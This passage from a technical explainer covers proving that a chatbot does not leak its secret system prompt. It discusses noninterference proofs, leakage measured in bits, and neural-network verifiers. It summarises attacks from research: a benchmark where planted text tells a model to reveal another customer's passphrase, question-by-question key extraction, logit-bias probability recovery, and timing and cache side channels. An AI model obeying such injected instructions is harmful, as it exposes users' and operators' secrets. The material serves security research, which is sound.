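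The same difficulty arises if the shop will reveal what its prompt means but not how it is worded. The release function must then give the same value for any two prompts with the same meaning, and nobody has a formula for such a function. Even with a formula, the chatbot would have to answer identically under every paraphrase of its instructions. Morris and colleagues' synonym experiment suggests that real networks don't do this, at least in their exact probabilities.

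A badly chosen release function can also make the proof worthless. If g returns the whole prompt, the precondition holds only when the two prompts are identical, so every chatbot passes. Every chatbot also passes if g returns the complete list of answers that the chatbot would give under a prompt. This g permits whatever the chatbot already does, though it may sound like a reasonable way to let the prompt influence the answers without leaking anything else. If g always returns the same value, it permits nothing, and the test becomes strict noninterference again.

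Injectivity is a problem even for the simple policy for the key. Two prompts with the same tone and discount rule but different keys are still different contexts, so under the theorem's assumptions they almost surely lead to different hidden states and, in general, to slightly different probabilities. Suppose the probability that the reply begins with "Sorry" is 0.500000 under one key and 0.500001 under another. Software can choose a token by drawing a number between 0 and 1 and picking "Sorry" if the number is below that probability. A draw of 0.5000005 picks "Sorry" under the second key and another word under the first. The triple covers every possible draw, so this one draw makes it false, even though a customer would see a difference only about once in a million tries. A chatbot that always chose the most likely token would hide such differences, except when two tokens were almost tied.

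### Permitted leakage in AgentSecBench

*AgentSecBench* adapts these ideas to language-model agents, which read outside documents and can use tools. Its definition of noninterference uses a function L that specifies the permitted leakage, a bad event that the agent must avoid, and a tolerance ε. If an attacker's untrusted text is replaced with harmless text that has the same value of L, the probability of the bad event may change by at most ε.

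The condition on L works like the condition on g in the two-copy triple. But the definition depends only on whether the bad event occurs, which makes it much easier to test but also weaker. For example, if the bad event is that the answer contains the key, the toy chatbot that prints the key backwards satisfies the definition.

One of the benchmark's three tests measures whether a model reveals a secret. The model receives a record that the user may see, another customer's record containing a made-up passphrase, and a comment telling it to reveal the passphrase. The user asks only about the first record. Each defence was tested against eight such attacks on each of two small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, for a total of 16 runs. With no defence, the models revealed the passphrase in 3 runs. Wrapping the outside text in markers that labelled it as data raised that to 9.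 When software removed the other customer's record before the model read the context, the models never revealed the passphrase.

Sixteen runs are too few to measure any of these rates precisely, and larger models may behave differently. The whole benchmark has 576 runs, half of them controls without an attack, and no control run produced a forbidden string. But the difference between labelling a secret and removing it doesn't depend on these numbers. If the remaining context is independent of the secret, apart from the permitted leakage, the answer can't reveal more than that leakage, whatever the network does.

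The test searches for an exact string, so it misses the same kinds of leaks as the filters described earlier. *AgentSecBench* defines leakage more generally as the conditional mutual information between the secret and the answer, which is the average number of bits the answer reveals about the secret to someone who already knows the permitted facts.

### Measuring a leak in bits

A secret with N equally likely values contains log₂ N bits. The shop's key contains about 95.3 bits. If a chatbot always reveals the first two characters, it leaks 11.9 bits.

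An average can miss a serious risk, though. Suppose a second chatbot prints the whole key in one conversation out of eight and otherwise reveals nothing. Its average leakage is also 11.9 bits, one eighth of 95.3. But after one conversation, a thief has a one-in-eight chance of knowing the entire key. With the first chatbot, the thief still has to guess 14 characters, and a single guess has about a 1 in 10²⁵ chance of being right.

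For this reason, some researchers measure leakage using the guessing probability, which is the chance that an observer's best single guess at the secret is correct. They compare this chance before and after the observer sees the output and express the ratio in bits, so each doubling counts as one bit. By this measure, the first chatbot still leaks 11.9 bits, but the second leaks about 92.

If an observer can receive at most n different outputs, seeing one multiplies the chance of guessing the secret correctly by at most n. This limit holds for any program, including one that makes random choices, so the analyst can apply it without knowing anything about the network.

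For a chatbot, the limit is too high to be reassuring. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁴⁰ possible sequences of eight tokens. A 128-bit key, a common size in cryptography, has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so eight freely chosen tokens can encode all of it. The shop's key would fit in six. Normal prose leaves less freedom, but if a chatbot had only two equally natural choices at each of 128 points in its reply, those choices could still encode a 128-bit key in text that looked harmless. This doesn't show that a network would encode its key this way, but a limit on the length of answers can't rule it out unless the answers are too short to be useful.

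### How small answers add up

The limit on guessing probability explains why a customer can extract the shop's key with 96 yes-or-no questions. Each answer has two possible values, so it can at most double the chance of guessing the key. That chance stays tiny for most of the questions and then rises quickly. After 50 perfectly chosen questions with truthful answers, a single guess succeeds only once in 42 trillion, but after 90 it succeeds about once in 39.

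Yes-or-no questions find a secret fastest when each one splits the remaining possibilities in half. Asking "Is the key this exact string?" rules out only one value when the answer is no. Guessing a four-digit code this way can take 10,000 attempts, while repeatedly asking whether the code is above the middle of the remaining range takes at most 14 questions.

Unreliable answers slow the customer down but don't stop them. If each answer has an independent three-in-four chance of being right, it carries at most about 0.19 bits, and finding the key takes roughly 500 questions or more. A policy that allows a small leak per reply must therefore also limit the number of replies, even for customers who open several accounts. No such limit is necessary if each reply leaks exactly zero bits, whatever the customer has already asked.

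The same accumulation can weaken the policy for the discount rule. Each reply may reveal only the discount due in that conversation, but a customer who tries many messages can work out when the shop offers one. The policy allows each of these disclosures, so a proof that the chatbot follows the policy would still be correct.

Morris and colleagues used repeated yes-or-no answers to recover probabilities from a service that returns only text. Their method requires the logit bias setting, which lets a customer add a bonus to the score of a chosen token. The customer has the service always return the most likely token and checks whether the bonus makes it return the chosen one. The customer repeatedly halves the range of possible bonuses to find how far the token's original score was below the top score, and doing this for every token gives the full list of probabilities. For a vocabulary of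 32,000 tokens and 16 bits of precision, this takes about 512,000 queries.

Nazir and colleagues showed that an attacker needs only a fraction of the list. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they estimate that about 4,600 of the 100,277 probabilities are enough. A provider can block this method by removing the logit bias setting, as some have done, but legitimate customers then lose it too.

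## When do two runs count as giving the same output?

The triple for the shop's key gives both copies of the chatbot the same random draws, but in real conversations the draws differ. The same question may get "Sorry, I can't share that" one time and "I'm afraid I can't help with that" the next, even though the key hasn't changed.

Letting each copy make its own random draws doesn't help. Barthe, Espitau and colleagues (2017) note in *Proving uniformity and independence by self-composition and coupling* that a random program followed by its renamed copy behaves like two independent runs. If a chatbot picks one of 100 equally likely wordings, two independent runs match only 1 percent of the time, whatever the key is. The analyst therefore has to control the randomness or compare the probabilities of the answers.

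### Sharing the random draws

Here, a run's seed means the full list of random numbers it uses. If two copies with different keys give the same answer for every shared seed, then each answer comes from the same set of seeds under both keys and so has the same probability. The two copies therefore have the same output distribution.

A program can fail the shared-seed test without revealing anything about its secret. Suppose a program holds a secret bit s, tosses a fair coin c that nobody else sees, and publishes the exclusive-or of the two, which is c if s is 0 and the opposite of c if s is 1. Either way, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it reveals nothing about s. But if two copies with different secrets share a coin toss, their outputs always differ, so the program fails the test on every seed.

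This program is a one-bit version of the one-time pad, an encryption method with perfect secrecy. *Probabilistic Couplings for Probabilistic Reasoning* (2017) proves the program secure by pairing the seeds differently. If the secret bits differ, heads in one run is paired with tails in the other, and the outputs match in every pair. Mathematicians call such a pairing a coupling. It must leave each run's probabilities unchanged, which it does here because swapping heads and tails keeps a fair coin fair. For longer messages, *A Monadic Framework for Relational Verification* (2017) pairs each random pad with the one that differs from it exactly where the two messages differ.

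Barthe and colleagues show that two distributions are equal exactly when some coupling makes the outputs always equal. Two-copy proofs therefore still work for random programs if the analyst replaces r = r′ in the precondition with a suitable coupling, though finding one can be the hard part.

Shared seeds can also mislead when the system is a chatbot. Suppose its software lines up the possible tokens from most to least likely and picks the one at a random point along the line. Under one key, the top two tokens are "Sorry", with probability 0.300001, and "Unfortunately", with 0.3. Another key swaps the two probabilities. The distribution barely changes, but the words trade places on the line, so about 60 percent of shared draws give a different word.

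Re-pairing the seeds is valid only if the observer can't see them, because anyone who sees both the coin and the published bit can work out the secret. If a service lets customers choose the seed, the seed is a public input, and the analyst has to give both copies the same seed.

### Possible answers and likely answers

An analyst who knows which outputs a program can produce, but not how likely they are, can use generalised noninterference. This property requires that every output an observer might see is possible under every secret.

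In *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety*, Beutner and Finkbeiner (2022) describe a program that reads a secret number h and a public number l. If h is greater than l, the program adds an arbitrary natural number to l and publishes the result. Otherwise it picks an arbitrary natural number and publishes that number or l, whichever is larger. In both cases the output can be any number from l upwards, so no output rules out any secret.

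Generalised noninterference requires that for all runs A and B, there exists a run C with A's public input and output and B's secret. Two runs of the exclusive-or program with secrets 0 and 1 can therefore give different outputs without violating the property, because a third run, with secret 1 and the opposite coin flip, gives the first run's output. No fixed number of runs can refute the property, because the system may contain another run that supplies the missing match. So generalised noninterference isn't a 2-safety property, or a k-safety property for any k.

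Self-composition alone can't check this property, because a proof about P; P′ covers all pairs of runs, whereas this property also requires a suitable third run to exist. Beutner and Finkbeiner treat this as a game in which an opponent makes the choices in the given runs and the verifier builds the matching run step by step. A winning strategy for the verifier proves the property. Since the verifier may need to know a choice that the opponent hasn't made yet, the method lets the verifier delay its moves. *Checking Satisfiability of Hyperproperties using First-Order Logic* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) describes a related property that requires every observation to be possible with one fixed dummy secret. For the shop, this would mean that any answer could have come from a chatbot with a blank key.

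These properties are too weak for most chatbots. A language model normally gives every token in its vocabulary a probability above zero, so unless the software discards unlikely tokens, every text up to the length limit is possible under every key. A chatbot that outputs its key in 99 conversations out of 100 would pass, because it would have a tiny chance of producing the same text with another key.

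### Measuring the gap between two distributions

Probabilistic noninterference also compares how likely each output is. In its strict form, used in *HyperPCTL* (2018), every pattern the observer might see must have the same probability from any two starting states that look the same to the observer. A network whose probabilities shift slightly with the key would fail this test, so practical versions allow a tolerance. *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (2019) lets the probabilities differ by up to ε, while *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (Ahmadian and Torfah, 2026) calculates the worst-case difference between runs with the same public inputs. A chatbot with a length limit always finishes, so it doesn't need the more careful definition that *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives for programs that may never finish.

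A common way to measure the gap is total variation distance. If P and Q are the distributions of answers under two keys, it is

d(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|

where the sum runs over all answers a. If a chatbot says "Sorry" with probability 0.5 under one key and 0.6 under the other, and otherwise says "No", the distance is 0.1.

The distance is also the most that switching between the two keys can change the probability of any event, such as a refusal or a discount offer. If a customer has narrowed the key down to two equally likely candidates, then after seeing one answer they can pick the right one with probability at most ½ + d/2, which is 55 percent in this example.

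Under any pairing of the seeds, called a coupling, the distance d is at most the probability that the paired outputs differ, and the best pairing makes the two equal. So if two copies are proven to disagree on at most 1 percent of shared seeds, d is at most 0.01. Disagreement on many seeds does not by itself prove that d is above 0. In the exclusive-or program, the copies disagree on every shared seed, but d is 0.

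A small distance can still allow a serious leak. If a chatbot prints its key in one conversation out of 10,000 and otherwise always gives the same refusal, d is only 0.0001 for any two keys. But one conversation raises a customer's chance of learning the key from 1 in 5 × 10²⁸ to about 1 in 10,000, and a customer who starts 10,000 conversations has a 63 percent chance of seeing it.

A ratio bound catches this. It requires, for every answer a and every pair of keys,

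P(a) ≤ e^ε × Q(a)

The chatbot above fails for every ε, because an answer that contains one key has probability zero under any other. If the bound holds with ε = 0.1, no answer is more than about 10.5 percent more likely under one key than under another, so an answer can change the odds between two candidate keys by at most a factor of about 1.105. The bound also keeps d below 0.05. However, a single answer that is possible under only one key breaks the bound, no matter how rare that answer is. Differential privacy, a standard for protecting training data, therefore usually combines a ratio bound with a small allowance for rare failures.

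### How small differences add up

A chatbot samples one token at a time, so an analyst might try to bound how much the key affects each token. Suppose the analyst proves that changing the key changes the next token's distribution by at most 0.0001 in total variation, whatever the text so far.

To bound the effect on a whole answer, imagine a chatbot that uses the first key for the first i tokens and the second key for the rest. Raising i from 0 to n turns the second key's chatbot into the first key's in n steps, each of which changes the rule for one token. *A Rate-Distortion Based Secrecy System with Side Information at the Decoders* (2014) lists the two standard facts needed to bound the total change. First, applying the same random rule to two distributions and keeping the earlier tokens leaves the distance between them unchanged, so each step adds at most 0.0001. Second, the distance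 between the first and last distributions is at most the sum of the distances between consecutive ones. The gap for the whole answer is therefore at most 0.0001 × n.

This gives a bound of 0.1 for 1,000 tokens. For 10,000 tokens the bound is 1, which is uninformative because total variation distance never exceeds 1.

A coupling gives a somewhat better bound. The two copies run in lock-step, with their draws for each token paired to make agreement as likely as possible. As long as the copies have agreed so far, they pick the same next token with probability at least 0.9999, so they agree on all n tokens with probability at least 0.9999ⁿ. The gap is therefore at most 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which is 0.095 for 1,000 tokens and 0.63 for 10,000. With a gap of 0.63, a customer choosing between two candidate keys could be right about 82 percent of the time.

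A chatbot would come that close to the limit if, before each token, it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking off to recite its key. Small shifts spread evenly across tokens add up much more slowly. If the key only changes each of 10,000 independent two-way word choices from 50 to 50.01 percent, the total gap is about 0.008. The per-token bound is the same for this harmless case and the dangerous one.

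Ratio bounds multiply from token to token. If no token's probability can grow by more than a factor of 1.0001, no answer's probability can grow by more than a factor of 1.11 over 1,000 tokens or 2.72 over 10,000. The bound is still informative at 10,000 tokens, but it requires a stronger proof because it has to hold even for the least likely tokens in the vocabulary. In either case, customers can increase the total number of tokens by starting new conversations, since ten answers of 1,000 tokens count the same as one of 10,000.

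### Token probabilities and other people's requests

The shop's postcondition, a = a′, compares only the answer texts. If the observer sees more than the text, the analyst has to add what else the observer sees to the postcondition.

Two identical texts have the same length, so a proof about the text also covers its length and anything else someone could calculate from the text alone. It does not cover token probabilities. If changing the key shifts the probability of "Sorry" by one in a million, a customer who reads only the text will hardly ever notice, but a customer who receives the probabilities to six decimal places could see the shift in a single reply.

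Real services make such differences harder to see. In *Quantamination*, Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) sent the prompt "Hello my name is" to a Llama model 20 times through the service OpenRouter, at a setting that should always choose the most likely token. The reported log probabilities still varied from run to run, so the analyst has to compare distributions again. Small numerical differences can also affect the text. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) found that these differences are enough to identify the system that runs a known model from its text answers alone.

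One source of numerical differences is other people's data. To save time, servers process several users' requests together in a batch. Many also save memory by quantization, which rounds the network's internal numbers to a small set of levels. In the 8-bit version that Foerster and colleagues describe, the spacing between levels is

(largest value − smallest value) / 255

If the server calculates the spacing between rounded values once for the whole batch, one customer's values affect how another's are rounded. If one customer's values lie between −1 and 1, the spacing is about 0.008 and a value of 0.30 becomes 0.298. If another customer's request adds a value of 10 to the batch, the spacing grows to about 0.043 and the same 0.30 becomes 0.302. These changes pass through the remaining layers and can alter the first customer's output probabilities.

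Foerster and colleagues tested how much this reveals on three small language models with 1 million to 135 million parameters. Each batch contained one token from the observer's text and one from a victim's, and the observer saw only the log probability of the most likely next token. In the runs that finished within four hours, the observer recovered 99.6 to 100 percent of the victim's tokens. When the secret text suited the model, 88 to 100 percent of runs finished. With a model trained on children's stories, only 12 percent finished on encyclopedia text and 8 percent on news text.

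Those were laboratory tests with batches of two, and the variation the researchers saw through OpenRouter might hide the signal in a real service. A simple fix is to calculate a separate spacing for each token, so that one user's values no longer affect another's rounding. Many serving systems already do this, but Foerster and colleagues found four widely used frameworks that either default to a shared spacing or offer it as an option.

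For self-composition, the function F(W, s, q, r) leaves out an input, because the answer can also depend on b, the rest of the batch. The analyst therefore has to copy the whole server. To show that the shop's key is protected from its customers, the analyst has to prove the triple for every possible b. To show that one customer's request is protected from another customer, the analyst has to treat that request as the secret.

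### What an eavesdropper sees

Someone watching the network can see the size and timing of the packets that carry an encrypted answer, even though they can't read it. Chatbots usually send an answer piece by piece as they write it, and encryption hides the content of each piece but hardly changes its size.

McDonald and Bar Or (2025) studied this observer in *Whisper Leak*. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to recognize the target topic from packet sizes and timings, then tested them on unseen versions of the question. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 98 percent on a measure that reaches 100 percent when the classifier ranks every target conversation above all the others. Amazon's Nova models had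 the lowest scores, at 71 to 78 percent.

Target conversations are much rarer in real traffic, so McDonald and Bar Or also projected the results to one target among 10,000 other conversations. For 17 models, they estimated that an eavesdropper could pick out 5 to 20 percent of the target conversations without any false alarms. They tested only one topic. They also found that adding random padding, sending several tokens at once and inserting extra packets each reduced the leak but did not remove it.

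The secret here is the customer's question, which the shop's analyst labelled public. The shop's triple does not cover this leak, because labelling the question public means assuming that the observer already knows it. Protecting the customer requires a second triple, in which q is secret and the output is the sequence of packet sizes and times.

### Response times and shared caches

Many servers keep a prefix cache, which stores the intermediate results for prompts they have already processed. If a new prompt starts with the same tokens as a stored one, the server reuses the results for the shared part, so the first word of the answer arrives sooner. When several users share the cache, a fast response can show that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

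*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports tests for such caches at 17 providers. In September and October 2024, the researchers sent random 5,000-token prompts and compared response times for new prompts with those for prompts that began the same way as an earlier one. They found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared caches among all users. At least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them, so these figures don't describe the current services.

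*The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, 2026) reports more recent measurements from llama.cpp, a server program that people run on their own machines. For each of four models, it compares the timing of 50 requests whose beginnings were in the cache with 50 whose beginnings were not. On one model, the average wait for the first token was 47 milliseconds for cached requests and 1,150 for the others. On the slowest model, the averages were 318 and 2,998. A simple time threshold separated the two groups perfectly for all four models, both on the same machine and over a real internet connection with an average round trip of 78 milliseconds.

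In simulations, the separation stayed perfect when the researchers added random network delays with a standard deviation of up to 100 milliseconds. At 500 milliseconds, the score fell to between 0.85 and 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. These numbers apply to the tested setup. According to *CacheSolidarity* (2026), the signal's strength depends on the length of the shared beginning, model size, server load and hardware.

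Ibrahim and colleagues also found leaks unrelated to timing. A missing permission check let one user load another user's saved conversation in all 200 trials, and the model then repeated a secret from it in 126. In a separate test with 12 users in succession, the prompts of 11 were still readable in the server's memory afterwards. An analyst who models only a single request to the network would miss both problems.

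A prefix cache changes when an answer arrives but not its text, because the stored results are the ones the network would have calculated anyway. A proof that the text never depends on the key therefore still holds on a server with a shared cache. But another user of that server could learn from response times whether it had recently processed a prompt with a particular beginning, including a system prompt. If the analyst adds response time to the postcondition, the triple is false until the provider separates the users' caches or hides the timing difference.

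Yan and Zhang (2026) take the second approach in *Mirage*. Their system keeps the shared cache but counts how many different continuations users try after the same sensitive beginning. Once the count passes a limit, the system delays answers so that requests found in the cache look like ones that weren't. They prove a bound on how much the timing can reveal after that point, and in tests on three models, attacks did little better than random guessing. The bound doesn't cover the first few requests, before the delays begin. Nor does it cover the answer text, the number of tokens or signals from the hardware, so a chatbot that printed its key on request would not violate it.

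## How large a neural network can be verified with two copies?

A proof can cover every possible prompt without trying each one. No computer could try them all, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵⁰⁰ prompts of 500 tokens. One line of algebra proves that x + x = 2x for every number x, and the lock-step proof for the checksum program covered messages of every length. Verifiers for neural networks also use ranges and formulas that stand for many inputs at once. They are limited by the amount of computation they need and by the error that builds up in the ranges as they pass through the network.

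### Is the question decidable?

A chatbot with limited context and limited answer length has finitely many possible runs, so the question is decidable in principle. Recent impossibility results concern models without these limits. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) studied guards, programs that inspect each output and either block it or let it through. They assumed that the model can produce every finite text, and proved that a perfect guard for a policy exists only if some algorithm can decide which texts the policy forbids. Someone with a perfect guard could classify any text by trying prompts and random seeds until the model produces it, then checking whether the guard blocks it. For some policies, such as forbidding every program that would ever perform a harmful action, no such algorithm can exist.

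A length limit removes the assumption. The forbidden outputs then form a finite list, and a guard that looks up each output in the list is perfect. Amer and colleagues add that for an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can produce the right list for every length limit, so the list may exist without anyone knowing how to produce it. Noninterference for a model with a length limit doesn't have this problem, because the model's own outputs determine whether it holds. Their policies also apply to one output at a time, while noninterference compares two. These results don't rule out a two-copy proof for a real chatbot.

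### Joining a network to its copy

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies an activation function. Verification researchers most often study ReLU, an activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. To self-compose a network, the analyst builds a product network, which contains two copies of every neuron and connection, with the same weights in both copies.

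Most existing verifiers take a range for each input and a condition on the output of one network. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, put two-run questions into this form by attaching two small helper networks. One generates the pairs of inputs to compare. The other turns the two results into a single number, which is negative if the pair violates the property. The analyst builds these helpers to express the conditions exactly, rather than training them. For the shop's key, the first helper would take a message q and two keys, k and k′, and send (q, k) to one copy and (q, k′) to the other. The second helper would calculate −|a − a′| for each pair of output numbers, which is negative whenever they differ.

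A chatbot runs its network once for every token, but the analyst only has to study one of these runs, provided the proof covers every conversation that could come before the token. If the next-token probabilities are the same under every key after each such conversation, two copies that share their random draws will produce the same full answer.

Exact equality is an unrealistic goal for a standard transformer, because Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different keys almost surely lead to different internal states. A more realistic goal is to show that the key has very little effect. The last layer gives every token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If changing the key never changes a score by more than δ, it never changes a token's probability by more than a factor of e^(2δ). If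 the shop wants no 1,000-token answer to be more than about 10.5 percent likelier under one key than under another, this argument requires δ to be at most 0.00005.

### How bounds move through a network

Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, ranges that certainly contain a network's values for every allowed input. Consider a tiny network with a public input q, a secret input k and two neurons:

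h₁ = ReLU(q + k)

h₂ = ReLU(k)

a = h₁ − h₂

Both inputs can be any number from 0 to 1. The ReLUs never receive a negative input, so they have no effect, and a = (q + k) − k = q. The output doesn't depend on the secret, k, although both neurons do.

The simplest method gives each neuron a separate interval. Here h₁ lies between 0 and 2, and h₂ between 0 and 1, so a lies between −1 and 2. The same calculation for the second copy gives the same interval, so this method proves only that a − a′ is between −3 and 3. The intervals don't record that both copies have the same q, or that both neurons within a copy have the same k.

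A verifier can recover the first fact by tracking the differences between the copies. The shared q cancels, so h₁ − h₁′ and h₂ − h₂′ each lie between −1 and 1. That puts a − a′ between −2 and 2, which is a better bound but still far from the true value of 0.

Recovering the second fact requires formulas, such as those used by CROWN, a common method that bounds the output with linear formulas in the original inputs and so can account for the same input appearing twice. In this example the formulas are exact: h₁ is q + k, h₂ is k and a is q. A few lines of arithmetic therefore show that the difference between the copies is 0 for infinitely many inputs. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a similar example for a single network, in which separate intervals make the final range twice as wide as it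 should be.

Linear formulas lose accuracy when a ReLU's input can be either positive or negative, because the function bends at 0. If x lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the tightest straight line above ReLU(x) is u(x − l)/(u − l), which is too high everywhere except at the two ends. Take a network that calculates

a = q + ReLU(k) − ReLU(−k) − k

for k between −1 and 1. Its output is again always q. But even with the best choice of lines, the verifier finds only that the terms involving k add up to something between −0.5 and 0.5, and hence that the copies differ by at most 1.

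To fix this, the verifier can split the problem into two cases, one where k is positive and one where it is negative. Neither case contains a bend, so the formulas become exact. Two copies give four combinations of signs, and the difference is 0 in all of them. This strategy, called branch and bound, can require a lot of computation because a network with n neurons of uncertain sign may need up to 2ⁿ cases.

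### Fairness proofs with 50 neurons

*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) applied self-composition to networks with up to 50 neurons. It built the product network and checked it with Marabou, an existing verifier. One of the properties checked, global fairness, closely resembles noninterference. Global fairness requires the network to put two people in the same class if they differ in a sensitive attribute such as gender and otherwise match within a small tolerance. The sensitive attribute corresponds to the secret, and the class to the visible answer.

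Marabou took 10 seconds to prove that a network trained on German credit records was fair with respect to gender, and 11 seconds to prove the same for age. It also tested a network trained on the American COMPAS data to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, and in 7 seconds found two defendants whom the network classified differently because of gender.

These checks count a pair only if the network gives the chosen class a probability above some threshold for at least one of the two people. For ethnicity in the COMPAS network, Marabou found violations at confidence thresholds of 0.5 and 0.99, each in under half a minute. At 0.999 it proved there were none, but this took 171 minutes.

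The threshold exists because small differences in the other attributes can push a borderline case into another class. Boetius and Leue explain that if nearby inputs always had to receive the same class, the network would have to give every input the same class, since a chain of small steps connects any two of them. For a secret, that is the desired outcome, because no change to the key should alter the answer. A secrecy proof therefore doesn't need the threshold, and including one could miss leaks, because chatbots often choose between several plausible words, and a key could change which one is chosen without any word reaching 99.9 percent.

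Marabou handles only functions made of straight pieces, so Athavale and colleagues had to approximate softmax. Their approximation uses the highest score and the second highest, and ignores how the rest are distributed. The other scores might be negligible, or they might all tie for second place. For n classes, this makes the top class's probability uncertain by up to

(n − 2) / (√(n − 1) + 1)²

plus a small error from the straight pieces. With two classes the formula gives 0. With three it gives 0.17, which for the COMPAS network left thresholds between 0.969 and 0.999 undecided. With ten classes it gives 0.5.

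A chatbot's classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, and the formula gives 0.99 for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. In the worst case, the verifier could show only that the most likely token has a probability between 0.3 and 99.7 percent. Athavale and colleagues say their method suits networks with two to five outputs. An analyst could avoid the problem in the last layer by comparing the scores directly, before softmax turns them into probabilities. But transformers also use softmax in every attention layer, where this shortcut doesn't work.

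### From 50 neurons to 9,518

Two-copy verifiers have improved since then. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SABRE, which tracks the difference between each neuron and its counterpart in the other copy. An earlier tool, RaVeN, also computed bounds on these differences. When these bounds are too loose, SABRE splits the problem by whether a difference is positive or negative, rather than by the sign of an individual neuron. It starts with the split it estimates will tighten the final bound most.

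The experiments tested global robustness, which requires close inputs to produce close outputs. They covered 817 problems on five networks, with time limits of 7 minutes to 2 hours per problem. RaVeN settled 115, and SABRE settled another 204, for a total of 319 (39 percent).

| Network's task | Neurons | Problems | Settled by RaVeN or SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 305 | 230 | 109 |
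| Handwritten digits, simple network | 1,034 | 156 | 85 |
| Small photographs | 4,862 | 158 | 33 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 42 |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional network | 9,518 | 156 | 50 |

The number of neurons only partly explains how many problems the tools settled. The network for small photographs has about half as many neurons as the largest digit network, but the tools settled a smaller share of its problems. Fukuda and colleagues found that the photograph network has many more neurons of uncertain sign. It was also the only network on which splitting by individual neurons worked better overall than SABRE. The two variants that split this way settled 28 and 31 extra problems, while SABRE settled 23. On the collision-avoidance network, SABRE settled 67 extra problems and the two variants settled 12 and 9.

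The image problems covered only small neighbourhoods, despite the word "global". For the digits and photographs, each neighbourhood contained the images whose pixels were all close to those of a chosen image, with a limit of between 2 and 12 brightness levels out of 256. The two images in a pair could differ by only 1 to 3 levels per pixel, so a person would struggle to tell them apart.

Verifiers that examine a single run can handle larger networks. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) report in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that the best can check robustness around a given input for networks with more than a million neurons, though going beyond a few million remains difficult. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each between its attention steps. It evaluates all of them for every token, so a 500-token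 prompt involves about 18 million neuron values, or 37 million with two copies.

### Attention

Attention lets the calculation for one token use information from others. The network scores each token it can use, softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of those tokens' values. Because raising one weight lowers the others, a verifier that bounds each weight separately loses a lot of accuracy.

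Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, solved one part of this problem exactly. They proved that if each score has a known range and each token has a fixed value, the weighted average is lowest when the scores of the lowest-valued tokens are at the top of their ranges and the rest are at the bottom. With K tokens sorted by value, the verifier only has to try K + 1 places to switch from top to bottom, instead of all 2ᴷ combinations of range endpoints.

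For example, suppose three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 2, and each exponentiated score lies between 1 and 3. The four switching points give averages of 1, 0.6, 0.71 and 1, so the minimum is 0.6. For a 500-token prompt, the verifier would check 501 candidates per average, which is easy.

The method made a large difference on some small image classifiers. One test measured how often a classifier's answer could be proved not to change when each pixel moved by up to 0.03. For a model that distinguishes zeros from ones using 16 tokens, the method raised the share of correctly classified images with such a proof from 20.3 to 77.8 percent. For a model that recognizes all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1 to 1.2 percent.

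The method also did worse on longer inputs. In a separate test on artificial attention problems, it certified 18 percent of cases with 4 tokens, 0.7 percent with 16, and none with 32, 64 or 128. Even the shop's tone instructions could easily be longer than 32 tokens.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi proved that no method can give a better bound using only the separate score ranges. A better bound therefore requires more information, such as the fact that two particular scores can never be high at the same time. Their tests covered one network run at a time, on models with a single attention block. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 blocks, so errors from the first would pass through 11 more.

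### Depth and memory

Vorobyov and Ilyushin's results illustrate how quickly errors can grow with depth. They split verification between two graphics processors, and one version of their software had to use plain intervals inside parts of the network. They compared its final bounds with those from CROWN. For a network with two layers of 256 neurons, the bounds agreed to within a ten-millionth. With four layers they differed by up to 5.6, and with six by up to 792. This method is crude, but every method that loses accuracy at each layer has some version of the problem. If each of 32 layers doubled the width of a range, the last range would be about 4 billion times as wide as the first.

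Their other version divided only the storage of the weights and left the bounds unchanged. It reduced peak memory use by 34 to 39 percent on wide, simple networks. They used it to prove a property of an image classifier with about 95 megabytes of weights, or roughly 24 million parameters. They also ran it on a transformer with 75,000 parameters, where it gave the same bounds as a single processor. That run was a test of the software, and they don't report a verdict on the property.

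A network's parameter count is a poor guide to whether a verifier can handle it. The image classifier's proof needed no splitting because the first set of bounds was tight enough. When splitting is necessary, the weights may take up little of the memory. In one network, the weights took up 1.5 megabytes, while the adjustable slopes of the bounding lines took up about 1.5 gigabytes. Adding processors to hold a bigger model doesn't help much with the memory those slopes need.

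### Why a key is harder than a pixel

In the image problems, a verifier only had to consider slight changes in brightness. One key can't be turned into another by a similarly small change, because the network represents each token by a list of numbers (768 in the smallest GPT-2), and replacing a token replaces the whole list.

The analyst could draw a box around the lists for all possible key tokens and try to prove the property for the whole box. But the box would also contain countless lists that don't correspond to any token. The property might fail on some of those even if the network ignored every real key, and the verifier couldn't then complete the proof. The analyst could instead check the keys separately, or in small groups with similar lists, but with about 5 × 10²⁸ possible keys, the groups would have to be enormous.

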